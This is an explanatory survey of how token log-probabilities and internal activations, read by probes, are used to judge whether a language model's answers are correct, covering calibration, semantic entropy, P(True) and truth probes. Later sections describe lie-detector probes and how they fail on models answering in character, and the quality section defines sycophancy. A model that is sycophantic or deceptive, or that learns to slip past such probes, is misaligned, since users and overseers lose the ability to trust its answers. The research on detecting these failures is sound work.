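# Internal activations and output log-probabilities as signals of language model response quality

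## What are the two signals, and where in the model are they read?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. Nothing in this loop checks whether the answer is right. False answers can therefore be as fluent as true ones, and the user seldom has a reference answer to compare them with, as Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *UQLM*, a paper on a software package for scoring answers as a model generates them.

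Two signals from a language model's computation might indicate that a response is poor. One is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The other is the activations, the long lists of numbers from which the model computed those probabilities. A single run of the model produces both, sometimes only a few arithmetic steps apart, and much of the argument over which signal is better is about those steps.

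### From a question to a probability

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that the model answers "Canberra" in two tokens, "Can" and "berra". (Real models may split the word differently.)

The model first converts each token of the question into a vector, called its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in, so the vector after each layer is the embedding plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, so the vector for the question mark can reflect the whole question.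 The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation, or hidden state.

The last stretch is short enough to write out. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the path for the Pythia, Llama and Qwen model families. A final normalisation divides the vector by its own scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The output matrix, or unembedding, turns the result into logits, one raw score z for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

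p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "Can" and "Syd" were the only possible tokens, a probability of 0.9 for "Can" would mean that its logit was higher by ln 9, about 2.2, and adding 100 to both logits would change nothing. Sampling software may also divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, as *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) notes. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and turns that 0.9 into 0.75, so a recorded probability is ambiguous unless the temperature is known.

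Each token's probability comes from the activation at the token before it. The probability of "Can" comes from the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the probability of "berra" comes from the activation at "Can". The activation at "berra" gives probabilities for whatever follows the answer, perhaps a full stop. The activation at the end of an answer is therefore a different vector from the ones that produced the answer's probabilities.

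### The log-probability of an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "Can" had 0.9 and "berra" 0.8, then "Canberra" has 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Long products get unmanageably small, so people add logarithms instead, which gives the sequence log-probability:

log p(answer) = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.105 − 0.223 ≈ −0.329

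Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised form, −0.164 per token. Exponentiating this value gives √0.72 ≈ 0.85, the geometric mean of the two probabilities.

Normalising is needed because every extra token multiplies the total probability by another number below one. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each come to 0.35, although none is less probable than "Can". *Language Model Cascades* (2024) adds that each token probability is an imperfect estimate and that the errors compound, so a short, poor answer can outscore a long, good one.

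Averaging can over-correct and penalise short answers, and it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens of a sentence have probability 0.99 and the tenth, a name, has 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.84, practically the same as for "Canberra". The package from Bouchard and colleagues also offers the minimum token probability, which would be 0.2 here. *MARS* (2024) points out that the normalised score does not correspond to an actual probability distribution.

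The evidence on whether to normalise is mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), an early source of the normalised score, found that it helped in translation and speech recognition, with one exception. But *TokUR* (2025) found that on three sets of maths problems, normalising made the log-likelihood worse at picking out incorrect reasoning, and simply preferring shorter answers was a competitive predictor by itself. The raw sum partly measures length, which helps when long answers tend to be wrong. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that normalising removes only some of the length bias.

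The distribution also has an entropy, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The average or maximum entropy over the answer's token positions is a common alternative to the log-probability of the chosen tokens.

All of these scores can be computed after the answer is written, in a separate run of the model. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used answers that Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models had written and human annotators had labelled. The dataset did not include token probabilities, so they fed each question and answer back through the model as one text and looked up the probability of the actual token at each position. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and the same pass also produces the activations.

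### The probe

Activations come with no ready-made score. Someone has to learn one, and the usual instrument is a linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its coordinates, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,097 learned parameters. The model's own weights stay fixed.

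Researchers train a probe for correctness by running the model on a set of questions, grading each answer right (1) or wrong (0), saving one activation per answer, and adjusting w and b until the scores fit the grades. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measures the fit with binary cross-entropy, which gives a loss of −log(score) for a right answer and −log(1 − score) for a wrong one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

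A probe needs labels because the vector w could point in any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and graded examples are needed to find one that tracks correctness. A log-probability needs no labels because the model's next-token training has already fixed how to compute it. However, choosing a sensible cut-off for rejecting answers, or turning the score into a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, still requires labels.

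Researchers have to choose which layer and which token to read. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) fitted a separate probe at every layer of small Qwen and Llama models (3 to 8 billion parameters), once on the last token's activation and once on the average over all tokens, and kept the combination that did best in cross-validation. Their probes looked for errors planted earlier in a chain of arithmetic, but the same method can be used for other labels. They used linear probes because these succeed only if the model's activations already separate the two classes along some direction. A more flexible classifier might reach high accuracy by learning complicated boundaries of its own.

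Probes usually read activations at the last token because attention lets it draw on everything before it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* also includes a probe that reads them immediately after the question, before any answer exists, to predict whether the model will get it right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reads them at the end of a prompt that asks a model to judge a program, where the model produces its judgement. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) pass the activations of all the answer's tokens to a small recurrent network, which is more powerful than a linear probe but harder to interpret.

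### What the output layer keeps

The logits are a fixed function of the last hidden state, so given the model's weights, the activations contain all the information in the next-token distribution. Huang and colleagues, who score customer-support answers from Llama 3.1 8B, argue that the distribution doesn't contain all the information in the activations. They say the output layer compresses a rich internal representation into vocabulary scores and the softmax distorts it further, so fine-grained differences in the model's state may be lost.

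It is an intuitive argument for probing, and it is a hypothesis. The algebra supports less of it than one might expect. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that the full distribution encodes the vector that enters the output matrix. Pick a reference token r. For any other token i,

log p(i) − log p(r) = (w_i − w_r)·h

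where w_i is now the row of the output matrix for token i. Each such difference is one linear equation in the unknown h, and a vocabulary supplies far more equations than h has coordinates. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, 4,097 log-probabilities suffice in principle. (In practice Nazir and colleagues used about a hundred extra, since some rows of the matrix nearly duplicate one another.) The softmax itself discards only the common level of the logits. The final normalisation discards the vector's overall size, and in some models its mean.

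Any loss of detail comes mostly from what people choose to read. A sequence log-probability keeps only one token's value at each position, from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. A probe can read a middle layer, as Huang and colleagues do at layer 16 of 32, and later layers may have overwritten the information found there.

The residual stream has room for information that the output matrix barely uses. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a relatively small share of its dimensions. The remaining dimensions can still affect the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B that write mainly into directions the output matrix barely uses. In GPT-2 they act through the final normalisation, which divides a longer vector by a larger number, shrinking the logits and flattening the distribution.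 Xu tested ten open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that changes along the directions that the matrix amplifies least had several times as much effect on the prediction, on average, as random changes of equal length, because those directions help to separate the leading candidates.

The logit lens sits between the two signals. It takes the activation from a middle layer and applies the final normalisation and output matrix to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

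logits at layer l = W · norm(h_l)

With it, one can check without labels whether "Can" already leads "Syd" two-thirds of the way up the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that in GPT-2 these early read-outs converge fairly steadily on the final one, but shows that in GPT-Neo-2.7B they stay biased towards certain vocabulary items until the very end. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) repeats an explanation from earlier work, that middle layers may hold their features in different subspaces from the final layer. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned linear map and an offset for each layer, which are trained to bring the layer's read-out as close as possible to the model's final distribution. This training doesn't need correctness labels either.

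For a fixed model, activations are a deterministic function of the text given to the model, so they cannot contain more information about correctness than the text does. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain version but is no use to a reader without the key. They instead measure usable information, meaning how well a limited family of predictors, such as linear classifiers, can predict a property. The practical question about the two signals is likewise how much a simple predictor can extract from each.

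Their method trains one reader on a baseline and a second on the baseline together with the activation, then takes the difference:

added value = performance(baseline + activation) − performance(baseline)

Testing what activations add to a baseline can give quite a different result from comparing the two separately, because two predictors with equal scores may catch the same cases or entirely different ones. In RoBERTa, an older language model, the separate comparison suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Testing what the activations added to the baseline showed that only the information already available from the word itself decays, while information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For answer quality, too, only head-to-head experiments can settle whether activations add anything to a strong output-side baseline.

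### Four things that "quality" can mean

Those experiments need a target, and "quality" can refer to at least four different ones. The first is correctness, meaning that a factual answer is true or a program does what it should. Even this depends on who writes the labels. In one dataset that Agnimo and colleagues use, a true statement counts as an error if the supplied document does not support it. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* rightly separates the correctness of a program from the correctness of a judge's verdict on it, since a judge that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict.

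Confidence is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. If a model gives a wrong answer with 20% confidence, the answer is incorrect but the confidence estimate is reasonably good. Token probabilities do not automatically measure how likely an answer is to be right. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) observes that training optimises them for likely continuations, not for factual statements or working code. For example, a model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which spreads out the distribution even though both answers name the same city.

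Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count. If the user adds "I think it's Sydney" and the model wrongly answers "Sydney", that may be sycophancy or an error the model would have made anyway. To tell which, we need to compare that answer with the one the model gives without the hint.

Human preference, the last of the four targets, is which response people choose. Their choice can depend on tone, length and formatting as well as accuracy, so they sometimes prefer the wrong answer. A signal that predicts one target well may predict another poorly.

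### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of a signal is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones receive 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six correct–incorrect pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

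*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes pairs of answers to different questions from pairs of answers to the same question. A probe can do well on pairs from different questions just by detecting which questions are hard, but this doesn't help it when both answers are to the same question.

A signal is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the example, the average score is 0.58 and 60% of the answers are correct, which is close, though five answers are far too few for a real test. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but lower the average confidence to 0.29, making the signal badly underconfident. Methods such as temperature scaling, which Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in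 Large Language Models*, adjust probabilities to agree better with observed correctness. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can repair calibration, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

Which signal does better can also depend on the measure. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict where a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to a shortcut. A probe had an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.727 for an entropy baseline, but the difference was well within the margin of error on 135 families of problems. Entropy had the lower expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

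### Three levels of access

Which of these scores an evaluator can compute depends on what the model's operator provides. With text alone, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. If the operator also provides token probabilities, the evaluator can compute log-probability and entropy scores. Probes and the logit lens require full access to the model's internals, which in practice usually means having a copy of the weights. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) compares confidence methods for models that take both images and text. It groups the methods by the same three levels of access, which it calls "black-box" for text, "token-logit access" for token probabilities and "white-box" for hidden states. The middle level is sometimes called "grey-box".

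Other authors use only two labels, which causes confusion. Bouchard and colleagues call a method white-box if it uses token probabilities, as does *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Agnimo and colleagues put logits and internal states under the same heading. A report that "white-box" methods did well may therefore concern only token probabilities, in which case it is not evidence about activations.

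## What do output log-probabilities say about whether an answer is right?

An evaluator has to combine an answer's token probabilities into one number. The simplest options are the sequence log-probability and its per-token average. Most alternatives try to fix one of two weaknesses in these scores. An average can hide one low-probability token among many high-probability ones, and the probability of a string depends on its wording as well as on the claim it makes.

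### Scores from a single answer

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, compare the usual scores on computer code, but the definitions apply to any text. Besides the length-normalised probability and the lowest token probability, they use the margin, which for an answer with L tokens is

margin = (1/L) Σ_j (p_j,1 − p_j,2)

Here p_j,1 and p_j,2 are the two highest probabilities at position j. The margin distinguishes a token chosen with probability 0.5 when the next most likely token had 0.45 from one chosen with probability 0.5 when every alternative was much less likely. The chosen token's probability alone cannot distinguish these cases because it is 0.5 in both.

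Entropy takes in more of the rivals. Bouchard and colleagues take the K most probable tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, compute the entropy H_j and turn it into a confidence:

c_j = 1 − H_j / ln K

This is 1 when one token holds all the probability and 0 when the K tokens share it equally. Averaging c_j over the answer brings back the dilution problem. Taking the lowest c_j avoids it, but the most uncertain position may be harmless, such as a choice between two equally good variable names. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) compromises by averaging the five highest entropies. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applies the same formula, with K = 100, only to the first token of the answer after any spaces, punctuation or prefix such as "Answer:".

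### One meaning, several wordings

Suppose that a model asked for the capital of France would answer "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.3. The most probable string has only 0.4. But two of the strings make the same claim, and the probability of that claim is 0.7. The entropies differ just as much:

over strings: −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 1.09 nats

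over meanings: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats

Three equally likely strings would have an entropy of 1.10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The first calculation therefore makes the model look as if it were guessing, but most of that apparent doubt is about phrasing.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the entropy over meanings as semantic entropy:

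SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) = Σ p(s) over the strings s in group c

Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so they estimated this from ten sampled answers per question. They used DeBERTa, a small language model, to test whether each answer in a pair implied the other, given the question, and grouped the two together if both implications held. On about 300 hand-labelled cases per dataset, this grouping was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% for CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage.

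With OPT-30B, an open-weight model from 2022, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than the entropy over strings. Just counting the distinct meanings among the ten samples gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the samples had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. The exact figures may not carry over to current models, because OPT-30B answered only about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly and the loose grading required only a moderate word overlap with the reference answer.

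Semantic entropy requires generating several answers per question. A discrete version replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group of answers that have the same meaning. The software package from Bouchard and colleagues includes this version among its text-only scores. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses a probe to predict semantic entropy from activations, which avoids sampling at run time.

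### What else goes into a likelihood

Grouping answers by meaning deals with paraphrase, but likelihood also depends on other factors that have little to do with truth. Because training rewards likely text, models usually favor common words over rare ones. A correct answer that uses an obscure synonym can therefore score below the same answer in everyday words.

Kuhn and colleagues point out that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. This can be false, for example when the reference answers are single words, as they mostly are in TriviaQA, because a long answer may then be a sign that the model doesn't know. In their experiments, normalising by length had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA.

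Token probabilities also rise as a text goes on, so an average can favour long answers. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, found that later tokens get higher probabilities because they have more context, and that probabilities also rise within each sentence with distance from the last punctuation mark. Their correction multiplies each token's probability by weights that shrink with its position in the answer and in the sentence, but someone has to choose how fast the weights shrink.

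### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) avoids much of this by asking the model to judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". This is still a token probability, but the token stands for a judgement about the answer, so the answer's length and wording no longer affect the score directly.

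Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, word completion, arithmetic, school maths and programming. The largest model's answers were right far more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall. This result depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, scores were typically near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, rather than how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped a lot on short answers, but less on programs and written-out maths.

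A model has already assigned its own answer enough probability to generate it, which may make errors in that answer harder for it to detect. Consistent with that, models of every size separated right from wrong answers more accurately when the answers came from smaller models. Self-evaluation also seems to need a capable model. Kuhn and colleagues found that it did much worse than semantic entropy on OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, though they used ten worked examples instead of the original twenty.

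### Scoring the answer text or the option letter

Multiple-choice tests show the wording problem especially clearly because there are two common ways to read a choice from the same model. In cloze scoring, the evaluator computes the log-probability of each option's text following the question, often divides it by length, and takes the option with the highest score. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and so on, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters.

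Cloze scoring and letter scoring can disagree even when the model would usually answer correctly without seeing the options. Suppose the options for the capital of Australia are "Sydney" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". A model might start a free answer with "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.1, but follow "Canberra" with "in the Australian Capital Territory" only 5% of the time. The long option then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so cloze scoring picks Sydney. With letter scoring, each option is a single token, so the extra words don't lower Canberra's score in this way.

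Kadavath and colleagues say their large models were well calibrated with lettered options because the models could see the options. Without them, a model has to spread its probability over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Judges that grade by the probability of a score token avoid the same problem. But letter probabilities only measure how the model weighs the listed options against each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Cloze and letter scores for the same model and test are therefore not interchangeable, and anyone reporting accuracy needs to specify which one they used.

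### Between questions and within one question

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested how closely probability follows correctness in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used eight ways of choosing tokens and six benchmarks covering maths, science, medicine, code and instruction-following. They compared answers to different questions in the same benchmark, and repeated answers to one question.

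Across different questions, more probable answers were generally right more often, at least for models that had post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The relation was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. Models without post-training showed a negative relation on the instruction-following benchmark. Some of the correlations are almost perfect, but they were calculated from the averages of ten groups of answers, and averaging removes most of the noise that an evaluator faces with a single answer.

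For repeated answers to the same question, the correlations were scattered around zero, and their average was above zero only on MATH500. Both findings make sense if sequence probability mostly tracks how hard the question is for the model. A signal of difficulty is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but nearly useless for picking the best of 32 attempts at one question. When Zenn and Geiping combined the attempts into a final answer, a plain majority vote usually beat one weighted by probability. Changing the sampling settings to produce more probable answers almost always made the answers more probable, but didn't reliably make them more correct.

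The relation between likelihood and correctness across questions was also stronger when the model was more accurate on the benchmark (a correlation of 0.66 for models without post-training and 0.59 for those with it). So likelihood tends to be least informative on the tasks where a model makes the most mistakes, which limits its use as a warning signal.

Shi and colleagues tested how log-probability relates to correctness by accepting only answers above a threshold and checking how often accepting or rejecting was the right decision. Decisions improved quickly as the threshold rose to −2.5, changed little with further increases, and got much worse above −1.0 because the threshold rejected many correct answers. They conclude that probability is useful for screening out very poor answers but should not be maximised. The first conclusion is well supported. The decline above −1.0 is weaker evidence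 for the second than it seems, since a strict enough threshold would reject correct answers even if quality rose steadily with probability. Zenn and Geiping's results on repeated answers are a better argument against maximising probability.

### Long reasoning and divergent tokens

A solution to a maths problem may run to thousands of tokens, most of them grammar, copied numbers and routine algebra with probabilities near 1, so the average token probability stays high even if one step is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, measured this effect in eight open-weight Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on four sets of competition problems. Three scores computed over the whole solution ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74, but they differed from actual accuracy by an average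 of 32.7 to 42.4 percentage points (expected calibration error).

An existing method, UQAC, selects the tokens that the model's attention links to the final answer and multiplies their probabilities. Li and colleagues kept the token selection but replaced each selected token's probability, first with the solution's mean token probability and then with one constant for all solutions. Calibration generally improved both times. With a constant, the score depends only on how many tokens the method selected, so the tokens' specific probabilities apparently did not account for the method's calibration.

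They therefore built a score on a count. A second, smaller model reads the finished solution, and at each position the method compares the two models' next-token distributions P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

If one model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" 0.1, and the other model has them the other way round, the divergence is 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits. That is just over the threshold of 0.50 for the Qwen2.5 models, so the token counts as divergent. With m divergent tokens, the simplest version of the score is

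confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m, with a minimum of 0.05

A second version raises the mean token probability to the power m + 4. For a mean of 0.95 and three divergent tokens (m = 3), the first version gives 0.68 and the second gives 0.70.

The count alone reduced the average calibration error to 13.0 points, with an AUROC of 0.753. The version that keeps the mean probability had an error of 13.2 points and an AUROC of 0.808. The gain in ranking is stronger evidence than the gain in calibration, because the calibration comparison was uneven. Li and colleagues tuned the divergence threshold on 100 problems per model family but did not rescale the whole-solution scores.

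The reported calibration errors may not hold for the full problem sets. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.1% of one set, so an overconfident score could be off by at most 23.9 points, yet the table lists an error of 43.6 for the length-normalised probability. Li and colleagues computed the errors on repeated subsamples, which must have contained a larger share of wrong solutions than the full set. The count may also have a weakness, because longer solutions offer more places to disagree, and preferring short answers was a competitive predictor in earlier work on maths problems.

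The method can also score a model whose only available output is text, by having two outside models read the solution. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this gave a calibration error of 13.7–16.3 points, compared with 32.1–40.2 for the confidence the model stated in words. But it was often worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On the AIME 2024 problems, replacing one form of stated confidence with the method's count lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.671.

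### Programs

One wrong operator can break a program, so code is a good test of whether averaging hides decisive tokens. Bouchard and colleagues had five closed models write solutions to 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL (a language for querying databases), and compared each score with the results of tests or reference queries. These are the AUROCs for two of the models:

| Score | Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Python, GPT-4o | SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL, GPT-4o |
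|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.580 | 0.729 | 0.529 | 0.646 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.602 | 0.679 |
| Lowest entropy-based confidence | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.623 | 0.706 |
| P(True) | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.695 | 0.818 |
| Functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.745 | 0.775 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, scoring an answer by its least probable token instead of the average over all tokens raises the AUROC from 0.580 to 0.762. The same change lowers it slightly for GPT-4o, so dilution from averaging does not fully explain the results. Among scores that use a single generation, the lowest entropy-based confidence performed best in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Token scores were weakest on SQL, possibly because its rigid syntax makes most tokens predictable whether or not the query is right.

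Functional entropy is a version of semantic entropy that groups two programs together if a language model judges that they would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. This change was needed because the usual language-inference model put nearly all programs into one group, so ordinary semantic entropy performed close to chance. Functional entropy needs extra samples and calls to the judge model, although five samples worked almost as well as ten. On Java, its advantage was small, and the lowest token probability sometimes did as well or better.

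*Code Is More Than Text* reports that, on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, the average of the five highest token entropies had a mean AUROC of 0.728 over four Python benchmarks. This equalled the best baseline that used several samples, with less than a third of the compute. AUROC ranged from 0.570 on a set of basic exercises to 0.813 on introductory competition problems. Entropy on code tokens alone gave 0.716, while entropy on comments gave 0.375, meaning that programs with less certain comments were more often correct.

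High entropy doesn't reliably mark the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* trained classifiers on Qwen3-Coder's activations at selected tokens, and the classifiers predicted correctness better from low-entropy tokens than from high-entropy ones.

### Confident errors

All these scores depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If training has made it strongly associate Australia with Sydney, each token of "Sydney" gets a high probability, ten samples all give the same answer, and P(True) relies on the same faulty association.

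Low-entropy errors are common. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B got 79 of 164 programs wrong, and many of the wrong programs had a mean token entropy as low as that of the correct ones. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) covers seven datasets of questions and summaries. For 39% to 99% of the queries where the model hallucinated, depending on the dataset, all the samples were grouped as having the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was exactly zero.

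Token probabilities recover part of this loss. In those single-meaning cases, median token uncertainty was higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers had lower token uncertainty than the median sound answer. A cut-off low enough to catch any of those would also reject at least half of the sound answers in the same group.

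## What do internal activations say about whether an answer is right?

Output scores miss many confident errors. Researchers turned to activations partly because they hoped to find a signal there that would still separate true from false in these cases.

### Two early searches for a truth signal

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model has to represent whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. The sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well correct a misconception, whereas the sentence after the true version is more likely to move on to other planets. A model could represent this and still write falsehoods, because it commits to one token at a time and can begin a sentence that has few true endings, such as "Pluto is the smallest".

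"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used a dataset of 6,084 short true and false statements on six topics, most of them drawn from tables. False statements from the tables used a value from another row, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. The paper trained a small neural network to label each statement true or false from a language model's activation at the last token. The network trained on five topics and was tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, against 50% for guessing. Each figure is for the best of five layers, chosen by accuracy on the test topics, which inflates it somewhat.

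Accuracy was lower on sentences the model had written itself. On 245 sentences from OPT-6.7B, it was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it reached 71% only after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the labelled sentences to choose a stricter cut-off. The table-based statements may be part of the reason. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* argues that synthetic datasets of this kind lack realism, which limits how far the findings extend to a model's own text.

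Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of them is true. A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all questions of

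loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes unconfident outputs. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activations of the "Yes" texts, and did the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the probe could just detect whether a text ended in "Yes" or "No".

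Averaged over ten datasets and five models, including T5 and GPT-J, the probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer with the higher log-probability, after correcting for bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The first probe's training loss doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

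They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Results like this made activations look promising, but this one comes from a single model, since the prefix had little effect on the other models' answers.

### Why the loss can settle on something other than truth

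Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question instead of the truth of the answer. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" to every question with more than ten words and "No" to all others. Its scores would be complementary and fully confident, so its loss would be zero.

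The proof shows only that such probes exist. Most of them might not be expressible as linear probes, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method learns in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly.

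A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes learned her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This makes sense given the loss, because exactly one of the two completions agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is true.

The loss may not be the main reason the method makes the predictions it does. Farquhar and colleagues got similar predictions without requiring consistency, by taking the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, which is the final word, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

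Labels avoid this ambiguity, but they don't settle whether a probe has learned what is true or what the speaker believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on three models answering as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character.

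### How to make a correctness probe

Some studies use internal activations to predict whether a model's own answer to a question is right, which is a narrower target than truth in general. Two of the main ones are *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) and *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025). Their methods differ in detail but follow the same steps.

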